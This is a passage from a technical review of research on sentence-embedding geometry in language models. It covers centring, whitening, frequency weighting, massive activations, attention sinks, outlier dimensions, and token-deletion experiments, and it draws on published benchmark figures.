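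For static vectors, the effect of centring on agreement with human ratings depended on how the mean was computed. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) reports that subtracting a mean that counted each vocabulary word once lowered the STS-B score of GloVe averages from 46.17 to 45.17 and that of word2vec averages from 56.98 to 55.85. Subtracting a mean weighted by word frequency raised the scores to 52.25 and 58.84. A mean taken over the tokens of a running text is weighted this way automatically.

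### Whitening

Whitening rescales the principal components instead of deleting them. It subtracts the mean μ and divides the position along each component by the standard deviation there:

x′ = [u₁ · (x − μ) / √λ₁, u₂ · (x − μ) / √λ₂, …]

After whitening, the variance is 1 in every direction. In the earlier example, the four sentence vectors (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1) have structure on the first axis and topic on the second. Whitening turns them into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The cosine between sentences with the same structure falls from 0.88 to 0, and the cosine between sentences on the same topic rises from −0.88 to 0. Structure and topic now contribute equally to the cosine, whereas deleting the first component leaves only topic.

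*Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) applied this transformation to BERT's sentence vectors, and *WhiteningBERT* (2021) proposed the same one. Su's team estimated the mean and components from either a separate collection of sentences or the benchmark's own sentences, without using its ratings.

| Treatment of BERT's sentence vectors | STS-B | SICK-R | All seven |
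|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.04 | 63.75 | 63.7 |
| Whitening, fitted on other sentences | 68.19 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Whitening, fitted on the benchmark's sentences | 71.34 | 60.6 | 69.2 |

Su and colleagues got the starting score of 59.04 by averaging BERT's first and last layers, while the last layer alone scores about 47. Including the first layer therefore adds about 12 points without changing any direction, which is more than half of BERT's gain from cluster-based removal on STS-B.

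Full whitening is reversible and loses no structural information, because anyone who knows the mean and the components can recover the original vectors exactly. It still raises the STS-B score by 12 points. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* uses a learned transformation that is also reversible, and it reached 70.72 from the same starting point. Higher scores evidently require only a change in how much each direction counts, not a loss of information.

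Su and colleagues also tried keeping only the 256 largest components after whitening, and scored 71.43 on STS-B. Unlike removal, this keeps the dominant components and discards the 512 smallest. However, whitening gives all the components equal variance, so a dominant component that originally held, say, 30% of the variance holds only 0.4% among the remaining 256, which has almost the same effect as deleting it. The result is therefore consistent with dominant directions carrying structure, or anything else that people ignore when they rate meaning.

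The version of whitening that did best overall lowered BERT's score on SICK-R by 3 points, which is a reason not to treat evenness as a goal.

### Giving common tokens less weight

Another family of remedies leaves the directions alone and changes how much each token contributes to the average. The best known is due to Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, who worked with static vectors. They give a word with frequency p the weight

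a / (a + p)

where a is a small constant, typically between 0.0001 and 0.001. "The" makes up about 5.9% of English text, so with a = 0.001 it has a weight of 0.017, while a rare word such as "isotropy" has a weight of almost exactly 1. The method then deletes the first principal component of the resulting sentence vectors. As Mu and Viswanath point out, this component depends on the dataset, whereas they compute theirs from the vocabulary.

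The weights and the deletion have partly the same effect. Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2020), in *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings*, noticed that the original evaluation compared the full method with a plain average that kept its first component. When they deleted the first component from both, the advantage of the weights shrank but remained statistically significant. The overlap makes sense if the first component of the sentence vectors largely reflects their common words.

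Yokoi and colleagues went further and used word frequency when computing the mean and the principal components. Their STS-B scores show how much this matters:

| Treatment | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Global removal | 54.28 | 56.98 |
| Whitening, each word counted once | 52.21 | 56.03 |
| Arora and colleagues' method | 58.70 | 63.04 |
| Whitening, words counted by frequency | 66.92 | 66.50 |

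The frequency-weighted mean lies close to words such as "the" and "of". Subtracting it shortens these words' vectors, which reduces their influence on a sentence's average. The procedure nominally changes the shape of the space, but it also works as a frequency weighting. A static vector for "the" is the same in every sentence, so it can't encode how a particular sentence is built. The 21-point gain for GloVe therefore doesn't involve information about sentence structure.

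Cluster-based removal could work in a similar way. If most full stops share a cluster, centring moves them all close to the origin, and deleting the 12 largest components shortens them further. A cluster of many different nouns probably has more variation left after the same steps. The full stops would then have shorter vectors than the nouns and contribute little to the average in mean pooling. Rajaee and Pilehvar don't report vector lengths after removal. Scaling all token vectors to the same length before averaging would show whether this effect matters.

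### Leaving tokens out of the average

The simplest way to isolate the contribution of common tokens is to skip them when averaging. *ConSERT* ran each sentence through BERT as usual but left the most frequent tokens out of the average. Leaving out the 34 most frequent, including BERT's two special tokens, gave the highest mean score on the seven STS datasets, 61.66, up from 53.86 with all tokens included. This gain of 7.8 points is close to the 7.6 points Rajaee and Pilehvar gained from global removal, although the two studies differ in layers and scoring. Neither result shows why the common tokens lowered the scores. Their vectors may have carried the structure of the sentence, or they may have diluted the average.

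Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *PromptBERT*, ran a similar test on vectors that contain no context. They averaged the starting vectors of the tokens, before the first layer, and left out more and more kinds of token:

| Left out of the average | BERT (uncased) | BERT (cased) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.02 | 56.93 | 55.88 |
| Frequent tokens | 59.65 | 60.27 | 65.41 |
| Also pieces of words | 62.20 | 64.83 | 64.89 |
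| Also tokens with capitals | – | 65.07 | 65.06 |
| Also punctuation | 63.10 | 66.05 | 67.64 |

Removing punctuation in the last step adds 0.9, 1.0 and 2.6 points. These gains probably understate the effect of punctuation, because the most common marks may already have been removed with the frequent tokens. The list of frequent tokens also includes content words such as "woman" and "dog", so the second row doesn't isolate the effect of stop words either.

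An average of starting vectors can still reflect which function words a sentence contains, but not how the words fit together. For example, "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." share three tokens. For uncased BERT, leaving out frequent tokens and punctuation accounts for about 4.5 points without context, compared with 7.8 with context. The remaining difference of roughly three points could come from structure that common tokens pick up from their context, though some of it may be due to the special tokens or to differences between the two lists.

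These results also count against anisotropy as the main cause. RoBERTa gained the most, although its starting vectors have an average cosine of only 0.02. In uncased BERT, the last layer has a lower average cosine between sentences than the starting vectors (0.49 versus 0.83) but a worse STS score. Jiang and colleagues concluded that high cosines and the bias from frequent tokens are separate problems.

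The most extreme test comes from Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, who gave each token a random vector. Random vectors contain no grammar and no meaning, only the identity of the token. With suitable weights and rescaling, averages of them came close to BERT on STS. The weights follow inverse document frequency:

idf = log(N / df)

where N is the number of texts and df the number that contain the token. Random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the cosine of two averages mostly counts shared tokens. For the crying man and the dancing woman it is about 0.6. Now suppose that out of 1,000 sentences, 900 contain a full stop, 600 "a", 400 "is", 100 "man", 80 "woman", 10 "dancing" and 2 "crying". With idf weights, the cosine falls to 0.03. The similarity between the two patterns disappears from the score, even though no vector ever encoded a pattern.

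Stankevičius and Lukoševičius also measured how much the remedies overlap in BERT. With each sentence placed in a prompt template, the average score over eight STS datasets was 62.3. Weighting the tokens raised it to 69.2. Rescaling each coordinate of the sentence vectors so that its values spread evenly over a fixed range raised it to 67.3. Doing both gave 71.6, less than the 74.2 expected if the gains added up. Deleting dominant directions was among the weakest of the treatments applied to the sentence vectors. They tried deleting up to a hundred components and got the best result with two.

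Skipping stop words can help in other comparisons too. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the example of MoverScore, which scores a machine-written summary by comparing its token vectors with those of a reference text. The scores match human judgments more closely when stop words are left out.

Looking at individual sentence pairs could test the structural explanation directly. If structure inflates the cosines, the pairs that a model scores too high before removal should tend to share a grammatical pattern, and removal should lower their cosines more than those of other pairs that share as many function words. STS datasets already contain the sentences and human ratings for this comparison.

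### Extreme coordinates and multilingual models

A few extreme coordinates could also account for part of the gain. When Luo and colleagues clipped these outliers in BERT and RoBERTa, the best scores of both models rose on all seven STS datasets, in some cases by a large margin. But on STS 2012 to 2016, both models still scored lower than an average of GloVe vectors, so the outliers can be only part of the problem.

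In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) compared setting large coordinates to zero, cluster-based removal, and whitening on the same vectors from multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. They used two tasks. The first, Tatoeba, is to find the English translation of a sentence by cosine similarity, for 36 languages with up to 1,000 sentences each. The second is STS with the two sentences in different languages. The STS column gives the Pearson correlation, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four test sets (one Arabic–English, one Turkish–English and two Spanish–English).

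| Model and treatment | Tatoeba accuracy | STS |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, none | 50.35 | 6 |
| XLM-R, largest coordinate set to zero | 52.99 | – |
| XLM-R, 18 large coordinates set to zero | 60.09 | – |
| XLM-R, cluster-based removal | 69.01 | 31 |
| XLM-R, whitening | 70.03 | 33 |
| Multilingual BERT, none | 37.53 | 19 |
| Multilingual BERT, cluster-based removal | 45.79 | 26 |
| Multilingual BERT, whitening | 45.14 | 23 |

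The largest coordinate in XLM-R accounts for most of its anisotropy, contributing 0.77 of the 0.92 average cosine between random sentences. Yet setting it to zero raises benchmark scores by only 2.6 points, compared with nearly 20 for whitening. A coordinate that is high for every sentence raises all cosines together, so it has little effect on how candidates are ranked.

Cluster-based removal and whitening do about equally well, which again suggests that the gain doesn't depend on deleting directions. Hämmerl and colleagues applied both to finished sentence vectors, which is more telling. Rajaee and Pilehvar clustered tokens, so their method could find a cluster of full stops and delete the directions specific to it. In a sentence vector, the full stop is already mixed with everything else, yet cluster-based removal still worked.

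Much of this gain probably comes from removing differences between languages. In plots of XLM-R's vectors, the Arabic and English sentences formed almost separate clouds, and so did the Bengali and English ones. Centring each cluster brings these clouds together. Cluster-based removal raised accuracy by more than 20 points for Arabic and Bengali, but by only about 5 for German. A multilingual Sentence-BERT, already fine-tuned for sentence similarity, gained at most about two points on Tatoeba and did slightly worse on STS after either treatment.

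### Tests on newer models

Plain averaging still works poorly in much larger models. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that mean pooling gives LLaMA-2-7B, a decoder, 42.10 on STS-B and 47.06 on average over the seven datasets. Both scores are below those of BERT, which has only 110 million parameters. They don't identify the cause, because a decoder's early tokens have no access to later ones, and this can lower the score regardless of what the dominant directions encode.

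Newer models also give little reason to think that high STS scores require embeddings to be spread evenly through the space. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, computed the IsoScore of models trained to produce task-specific embeddings. With STS prompts, three large models scored between 0.04 and 0.08, below the 0.10 for averaged embeddings from plain BERT.

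*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tests a correction for the shared mean in current embedding models and reports improvements on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark, without further training. The study estimates each model's mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and uses it unchanged for every task, so, unlike in some earlier work, the correction can't adapt to the test data. It also compares the correction with global removal, whitening, and a control based on a random direction.

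A random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions holds very little variance, so removing one should hardly change a score. This control can therefore show that removing just any direction doesn't help, but not that removing the mean helps more than removing another large direction. Testing that would require a control direction along which the vectors extend about as far as they do along the mean.

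## What the first principal component encodes in large decoder models

Rajaee and Pilehvar studied three models that are small by today's standards. In decoders with billions of parameters, a single direction often accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the middle layers. This direction mostly separates a few tokens with enormous values from all the others, and those values hardly depend on the text's content. In some of these decoders, certain full stops lie far out along this direction, but that supports the 2021 account less than it seems to.

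### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median size in its layer. A short text gives about 40,000 values in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. The massive values are all in coordinates 1415 and 2533.

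The values jump to this size in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the jump to a single layer, and reports that the direction of the affected vectors is stable after that layer. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the small networks in a few early layers strongly amplify any token vector that lines up with one particular direction.

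Unlike outlier dimensions, massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them was a coordinate with massive activations. The affected tokens vary from model to model:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| The first token only | GPT-2, LLaMA2-13B, MPT |
| The first token and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B |
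| The first token, punctuation marks, and some words such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

### Attention sinks

Each attention head's weights add up to one, so the head can't give every token a weight of zero when none is relevant. Instead, many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token that contributes almost nothing, or the same thing every time. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", LLaMA2-7B's sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop, and Sun and colleagues found that together they add nearly the same vector to every token.

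Sun and colleagues suggest that the first token serves as a sink because it is the only one that every position in a decoder can attend to. Full stops have little meaning of their own, so a model loses little by overwriting them. The delay of a few layers may give other tokens time to pick up whatever meaning the sink had. These explanations are plausible, but they didn't test them directly.

To test what the massive values are for, they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned vector that attention could use as a sink. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. A built-in sink doesn't always prevent massive activations, though. OpenAI's GPT OSS models have a learned option to put attention weight on no token, yet Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found massive activations at the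 first token. They suspect this is because the option contributes no vector, so the model still needs a token to supply a constant one.

The exact size of a massive value in a particular text doesn't seem to matter. Setting the four massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their averages over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect.

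A full stop that has become a sink is therefore unlikely to store sentence structure in its largest values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* adds that the normalisation step before attention turns different sink tokens into nearly the same vector. This conflicts with the 2021 claim, which requires full stops to differ from one another according to their sentences.

### How a few huge values fix the first component

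Suppose a share q of the tokens are sinks with the same vector, at a distance D from the mean of the others. Let S be the total variance of the other tokens around their own mean. It follows from the law of total covariance that

share of the first component ≥ qD² / (qD² + S)

If one token in 100 is a sink, the sinks lie at a distance of 50 from the ordinary tokens, and the remaining variance S is 1, then the separation between the two groups accounts for about 25/26, or 96%, of the total variance. The first principal component therefore points from the ordinary tokens to the sinks, regardless of how the ordinary tokens differ from one another.

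Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a similar result for vectors without the mean subtracted. If the squared length of one token's vector is c times the sum of all the other squared lengths, a single direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured share almost exactly matched their full bound.

They also removed the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token, leaving the other tokens alone. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to at least 100 times their length. The attention sinks disappeared, and an entropy measure that is zero when all the vectors lie along one direction stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The link between sinks and the dominant direction is less clear in some other models,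 where sinks persisted after the direction had gone.

### The variance share in ten models

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the first principal component in ten decoders, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama-3.1-70B. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's vectors as sums of a few learned directions, and researchers often judge it by how much of the variance it reproduces. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first component.

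The experiments used Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at 128 tokens. In the middle layer, the first component's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The component was then recomputed without the first token of every text or any special tokens. Because some tokenizers put a special start token before each text, two models were also run without it.

| Model | All tokens | Without first and special tokens |
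|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its start token, the dominance comes entirely from one token per text. GPT-2's first tokens made up 1.3% of the sample, and by the formula above they would have to lie about 47 times as far from the other tokens as those tokens typically lie from their own centre. Without these first tokens, no single direction dominates. Without the start token, Gemma has no dominant direction, whereas Llama has huge values at other tokens as well as the first.

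The share also depends on text length, because a long text has proportionally fewer first tokens. In Pythia-160M, the first component held 88% of the variance in chunks of 128 tokens, 67% in chunks of 512, and 33% in contexts of 2,049. The ratio of the component's variance to the rest fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.5, roughly a factor of four for each fourfold increase in length, as expected if each text had a fixed number of huge tokens. A figure such as 97% therefore reflects the short texts used as well as the model. First tokens would weigh even more in a benchmark of ten-token sentences, where they would make up a tenth of the data.

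The share depends just as much on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% for the input vectors, 93% after the fourth layer and 64% after the twelfth and last, then drops to 6% after the final normalisation. In versions with random weights, it never exceeds about 5%. In Pythia-1.4B, it is already down to 11% in the last layer before normalisation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the same trend in other decoders, where the ordinary tokens' vectors grow in the late layers until the first token stands out less.

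This makes it hard to compare these results with those of Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), who measured isotropy in the last layer. It also means that massive activations can't explain what they found about full stops in GPT-2. GPT-2 has such activations only at the first token, so a cluster of sentence-final full stops contains none, and the dominant direction in that cluster must encode something else.

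Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the middle layers as compressed and suggest that this is why they do best on embedding tasks. On 32 tasks from the MTEB benchmark, several decoders peaked between 25% and 75% of their depth, scoring 10 to 20% above the early and late layers. The correlation may be real, but the explanation is doubtful. If one token with a very large norm accounts for the low entropy, the other tokens need not be compressed. They appear not to be in GPT-2 and Llama, where Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component of the remaining tokens holds less than 4% of their variance.

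### Which tokens carry the effect in Qwen

Delisle and Tan don't identify the tokens that keep the share at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but their other figures narrow down the candidates. They report the percentage of tokens with unusually long vectors, and the token counts imply the average length of their texts.

| Model | Tokens with very long vectors | Average text length | Very long vectors per text |
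|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.40% | 77 tokens | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.88% | 79 tokens | 1.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.87% | 77 tokens | 2.2 |

The last column is approximate because the percentages and the text lengths come from different samples. GPT-2's value is consistent with a model that uses only the first token. If Qwen's first token is always a long one, about half of its texts contain a second long token.

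A second experiment indicates that these extra tokens don't have a fixed position. Delisle and Tan replaced the first component's value at every token with either its overall mean or its mean at that token's position. They then measured the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Unchanged | Overall mean | Mean at that position | Random direction removed |
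|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

In Llama, replacing the component with its mean at each position works as well as keeping its true value. Apart from position, nothing the component encodes about a token, including its grammar, matters for predicting the next one. In Qwen, the mean at each position recovers only part of the loss, so some of the important tokens must occur at different positions in different texts.

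The first full stop or line break, which is a sink in LLaMA2-7B, would fit both findings. But an early "and" or "of" would fit just as well, and Sun and colleagues didn't classify any Qwen model. Listing the tokens with the longest vectors would settle the question.

In the newer Qwen3-8B, the first component's share of the variance is just as extreme, but perhaps because of fewer tokens. In the eighth layer, it was 99.7%. When Delisle and Tan dropped every token whose vector was more than five times the median length, they removed 0.8% of the tokens, and the component's share fell to 2.9%. Cut-offs of ten and twenty times the median removed exactly the same share of tokens, so there is a wide gap in length between these vectors and the rest. The texts had at most 128 tokens. If most were that long, 0.8% is about one token per text, which suggests that it is the first token. Holmström and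 colleagues' finding that two components hold 98% of this model's variance may have the same cause.

### Frequency, length and position

Delisle and Tan compared the first component in Pythia-1.4B with other properties of 65,535 tokens. The component was almost a direct measure of vector length, with a correlation above 0.999 even without the first tokens.

The rank correlation between the size of the first principal component, measured from the mean, and the token's frequency was −0.62 among first tokens and about 0.55 among the others. Yet a linear prediction of log frequency from the component explained only 0.2% of the variance. The two results differ because a rank correlation gives the small differences among ordinary tokens as much weight as the enormous gap between them and the sinks, whereas the gap mostly determines a linear fit. Across eight models, the component never explained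 more than 1.4% of the variance in log frequency, while the rest of the vector explained 92 to 94%. Unlike static word vectors, these models encode frequency mostly outside the top component.

The first principal component explained 17% to 26% of the variance in log position. At least some of this follows from the first token's huge value, since a marker for whether a token is first would partly predict position. The rest of the vector explained 68% to 95%.

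The first component also seems to encode little about meaning. Delisle and Tan averaged the vectors of each text and trained classifiers to predict sentiment, news topic and emotion. Using the first component alone, average accuracy on four datasets was between 38% and 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing among equally common classes. The full vectors reached 79% to 86%, and removing the component changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. The component can still distort cosine similarity.

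In GPT-2 and Llama, one token per text accounts for nearly all of the component's variance, so sentence structure is unlikely to explain much of it, although none of these measurements concerns structure directly.

### Coordinates that favour frequent next tokens

The last layer of a decoder has another kind of large value, found in its outlier dimensions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, define these as coordinates whose typical value is among the most extreme 1% in the layer. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and had them predict the first token of the next word. They then repeated the test with the outlier dimensions set to zero, and again with all the other dimensions set to zero.

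| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, unchanged | Outlier dimensions set to zero | Only outlier dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
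| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

In the first five models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards very common tokens. With only these dimensions left, OLMo predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages and a comma for 3,515, while Llama predicted "in" for 15,172 and a comma for 10,063. Without them, the predictions became more varied, and the number of different tokens Pythia predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116.

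A decoder scores each next token by multiplying the last layer's coordinates by that token's weights and adding up the products. In Pythia, the 36 outlier dimensions add about as much to the score of "the" and the other tokens whose scores they raise as the remaining 5,084 dimensions do. They raise these scores whether or not the token fits the context. When the right continuation is "States", they still add about 5 points to the score of "the", which the other dimensions have to outweigh. Macocco and colleagues therefore compare the effect of the outlier dimensions to a constant term.

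Outlier dimensions commonly favour frequent tokens, but three models deviate from this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the contributions of these dimensions to the final scores nearly cancel out, which explains why removing them has so little effect. OPT predicts "I" for almost every passage when only these dimensions remain, but this seems to be the model's default rather than an effect of the dimensions. In Stable LM 12B, removing them lowers accuracy by 19 points, yet the predictions become less varied and no token is clearly favoured.

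Frequency has a different meaning here than in the work on BERT and RoBERTa. Puccetti and colleagues correlated outlier dimensions with the frequency of the token the model was processing, while Macocco and colleagues consider the frequency of the next token. At a full stop, a decoder's last layer has to predict how the next sentence begins, so its vector there may depend on likely openings as well as on the sentence that just ended.

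The outlier dimensions also aren't necessarily dominant directions, since a dimension with a nearly constant value adds little variance. Macocco and colleagues don't compare the outlier dimensions with the principal components of the last layer.

### A sentence pattern, a sink and a frequent next token

The evidence for these three effects comes largely from different models and layers:

| Effect | What the value depends on | Models | Layers |
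|---|---|---|---|
| A direction sorts full stops by sentence pattern | The rest of the sentence, possibly only its length or function words | BERT and RoBERTa, disputed for GPT-2 | Presumably the last |
| A direction marks a token as an attention sink | Whether the token is first in the text or, in some models, an early punctuation mark | GPT-2 and many larger decoders, including Llama, Qwen and Pythia | Mostly the middle |
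| A coordinate favours a frequent next token | Very little, since it is large almost everywhere | Five of eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters | The last |

The text "A man is crying. A woman is dancing." would distinguish three readings of the first principal component in LLaMA2-7B. If the component sorts by sentence pattern, the two full stops should lie close together along it, because they end sentences with the same pattern. If it is the sink direction, they should lie far apart, because only the first full stop in a text has massive activations. If it favours frequent next tokens, both full stops should have large coordinates.

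Sun and colleagues, Delisle and Tan, and Macocco and colleagues did not run the nearest-neighbour test on structural groups. Acevedo and colleagues came closer in their work on DeepSeek-V3, but they compared whole sentences rather than single full stops.

The 2021 test would need a different design for a model such as LLaMA2-7B. When each text is a single sentence, the final full stop is usually also the first, so the model uses it as a sink. Across 100 texts, the model's largest activation had a standard deviation of 141, while ordinary values had a median size of 0.2. If full stops vary by a similar amount, their nearest neighbours by distance would mostly be those with a similar massive value. Putting the same short sentence in front of every text would give the model an earlier full stop to use as a sink, and the test could then use the later one.

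## Experiments that delete or silence punctuation and stop words

The nearest neighbours of a full stop's vector show what its largest differences from other full stops relate to, but not what else the vector contains or whether the model uses any of it. To find out, researchers have rebuilt texts from single vectors and deleted, zeroed or swapped punctuation and stop words to see how a model's answers change. The results suggest that these tokens hold content as well as structure, but some of the best-known experiments lack important controls.

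### Rebuilding a text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text one can recover from a single token. They took the token's vectors from all layers of a decoder and combined them into one vector eᵢ with a small trained network. They then gave eᵢ to a second copy of the decoder, which they trained to write out everything before the token. The score for token i is

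Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where P is the probability that the second copy gives to the actual preceding tokens. A low score means a good reconstruction. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested, and nouns had some of the highest.

Exact wording gives the best score, but meaning and structure also improve it. Suppose the text contains the word "film". If eᵢ held only the meaning, the second copy would split its probability between "film" and "movie", which adds log 2, or about 0.7, to the score. If eᵢ held only the grammatical pattern, the copy would spread its probability over thousands of nouns, which adds far more, though less than if eᵢ held no information. A low score therefore shows that eᵢ holds a lot of information about the preceding text, but not what kind.

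The ranking of word classes is also hard to interpret, because some texts are easier to guess than others. A fairer measure would subtract what the second copy can guess without the vector:

gain = log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ) − log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Razzhigaev and colleagues compare the scores themselves. The score leaves out the token wᵢ, so it doesn't count the information in a noun's vector that identifies the noun, while a comma's vector has little information of this kind to store.

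### Deleting tokens from the input

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted these tokens from the input of four decoders. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong, which hides simple facts in up to 4,000 tokens of book text. In one condition, GPT-4o removed only the stop words and punctuation marks that it classified as unnecessary for the meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models.

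| Deleted | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, BABILong | Mistral-7B, BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | 41.5 | 41.3 | 38.9 | 36.8 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| Stop words | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Stop words and punctuation | 35.1 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| Tokens chosen by GPT-4o | 40.3 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 31.2 |

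MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Deleting stop words reduced Llama-3-8B's margin over guessing by about a third, and deleting punctuation reduced it by about 6%. Razzhigaev and colleagues see this as evidence that models store context in such tokens. But deletion removes the word as well as its vector. Many stop-word lists include "not" and "before", and a question without them can have a different answer.

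The GPT-4o condition was meant to rule this out, and accuracy still fell. On BABILong, however, Mistral-7B did slightly worse with GPT-4o's selective deletions than with all stop words and punctuation removed, and so did Qwen2.5-1.5B (30.8% against 32.2%). Removing fewer of the same tokens shouldn't lower accuracy more, so noise or copying errors by GPT-4o may have contributed.

The most important omission is a control that deletes equally many other tokens. Without one, the results show that damaged text is harder to understand, but not that stop words and punctuation matter more than other tokens. Deleting as many nouns would very likely have done more harm. The effects of deletion also don't closely match the reconstruction scores. Determiners were among the best tokens for reconstructing a text, yet deleting the articles did not reduce Llama-3-8B's performance on BABILong.

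Text without stop words is also unlike a model's training data. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and tested whether they scored the grammatical sentence in a pair higher than the ungrammatical one. Deleting function words from the test sentences generally lowered accuracy more than keeping them in place and blocking all attention to and from them, which leaves the other words in their original positions. Part of the loss after deletion therefore comes from changed positions and unusual input.

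Unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation. One of their models was trained and tested on text without function words, and it still scored only 60.7%, compared with 72.7% for a model trained and tested on ordinary English and 50% for guessing. Another model, trained on text with the function words shuffled among their usual positions, scored 67.0%. Function words evidently supply grammatical clues that the remaining words don't replace. These experiments tested the words as input, so they provide little evidence about what the words' vectors store.

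### Keeping only the separators

In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) kept punctuation and hid other tokens instead, and they included the kind of control that the deletion experiment lacks. They let each token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attend to only three groups of earlier tokens: the first three in the text, the nearest 256, and all separators (punctuation marks and line breaks). For comparison, they replaced the separators with every fourth token, or dropped them and widened the window of nearby tokens to 380.

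| Distant tokens still available | Share of stored vectors, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| Separators | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| Every fourth token | 49% | 72.3% | 62.9% |
| None, with a wider window | 48% | about 71% | 63.4% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored almost as high with separators as with the full text. It scored about five points higher with separators than with a similar number of tokens taken at fixed intervals.

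It is less clear that the separators are useful because of their content. GSM8K problems are short, so the nearest 256 tokens usually include the whole problem. The distant text is mostly eight worked examples, which may mainly help the model format its answer. If some separators are attention sinks, keeping them may also keep attention stable without supplying any information.

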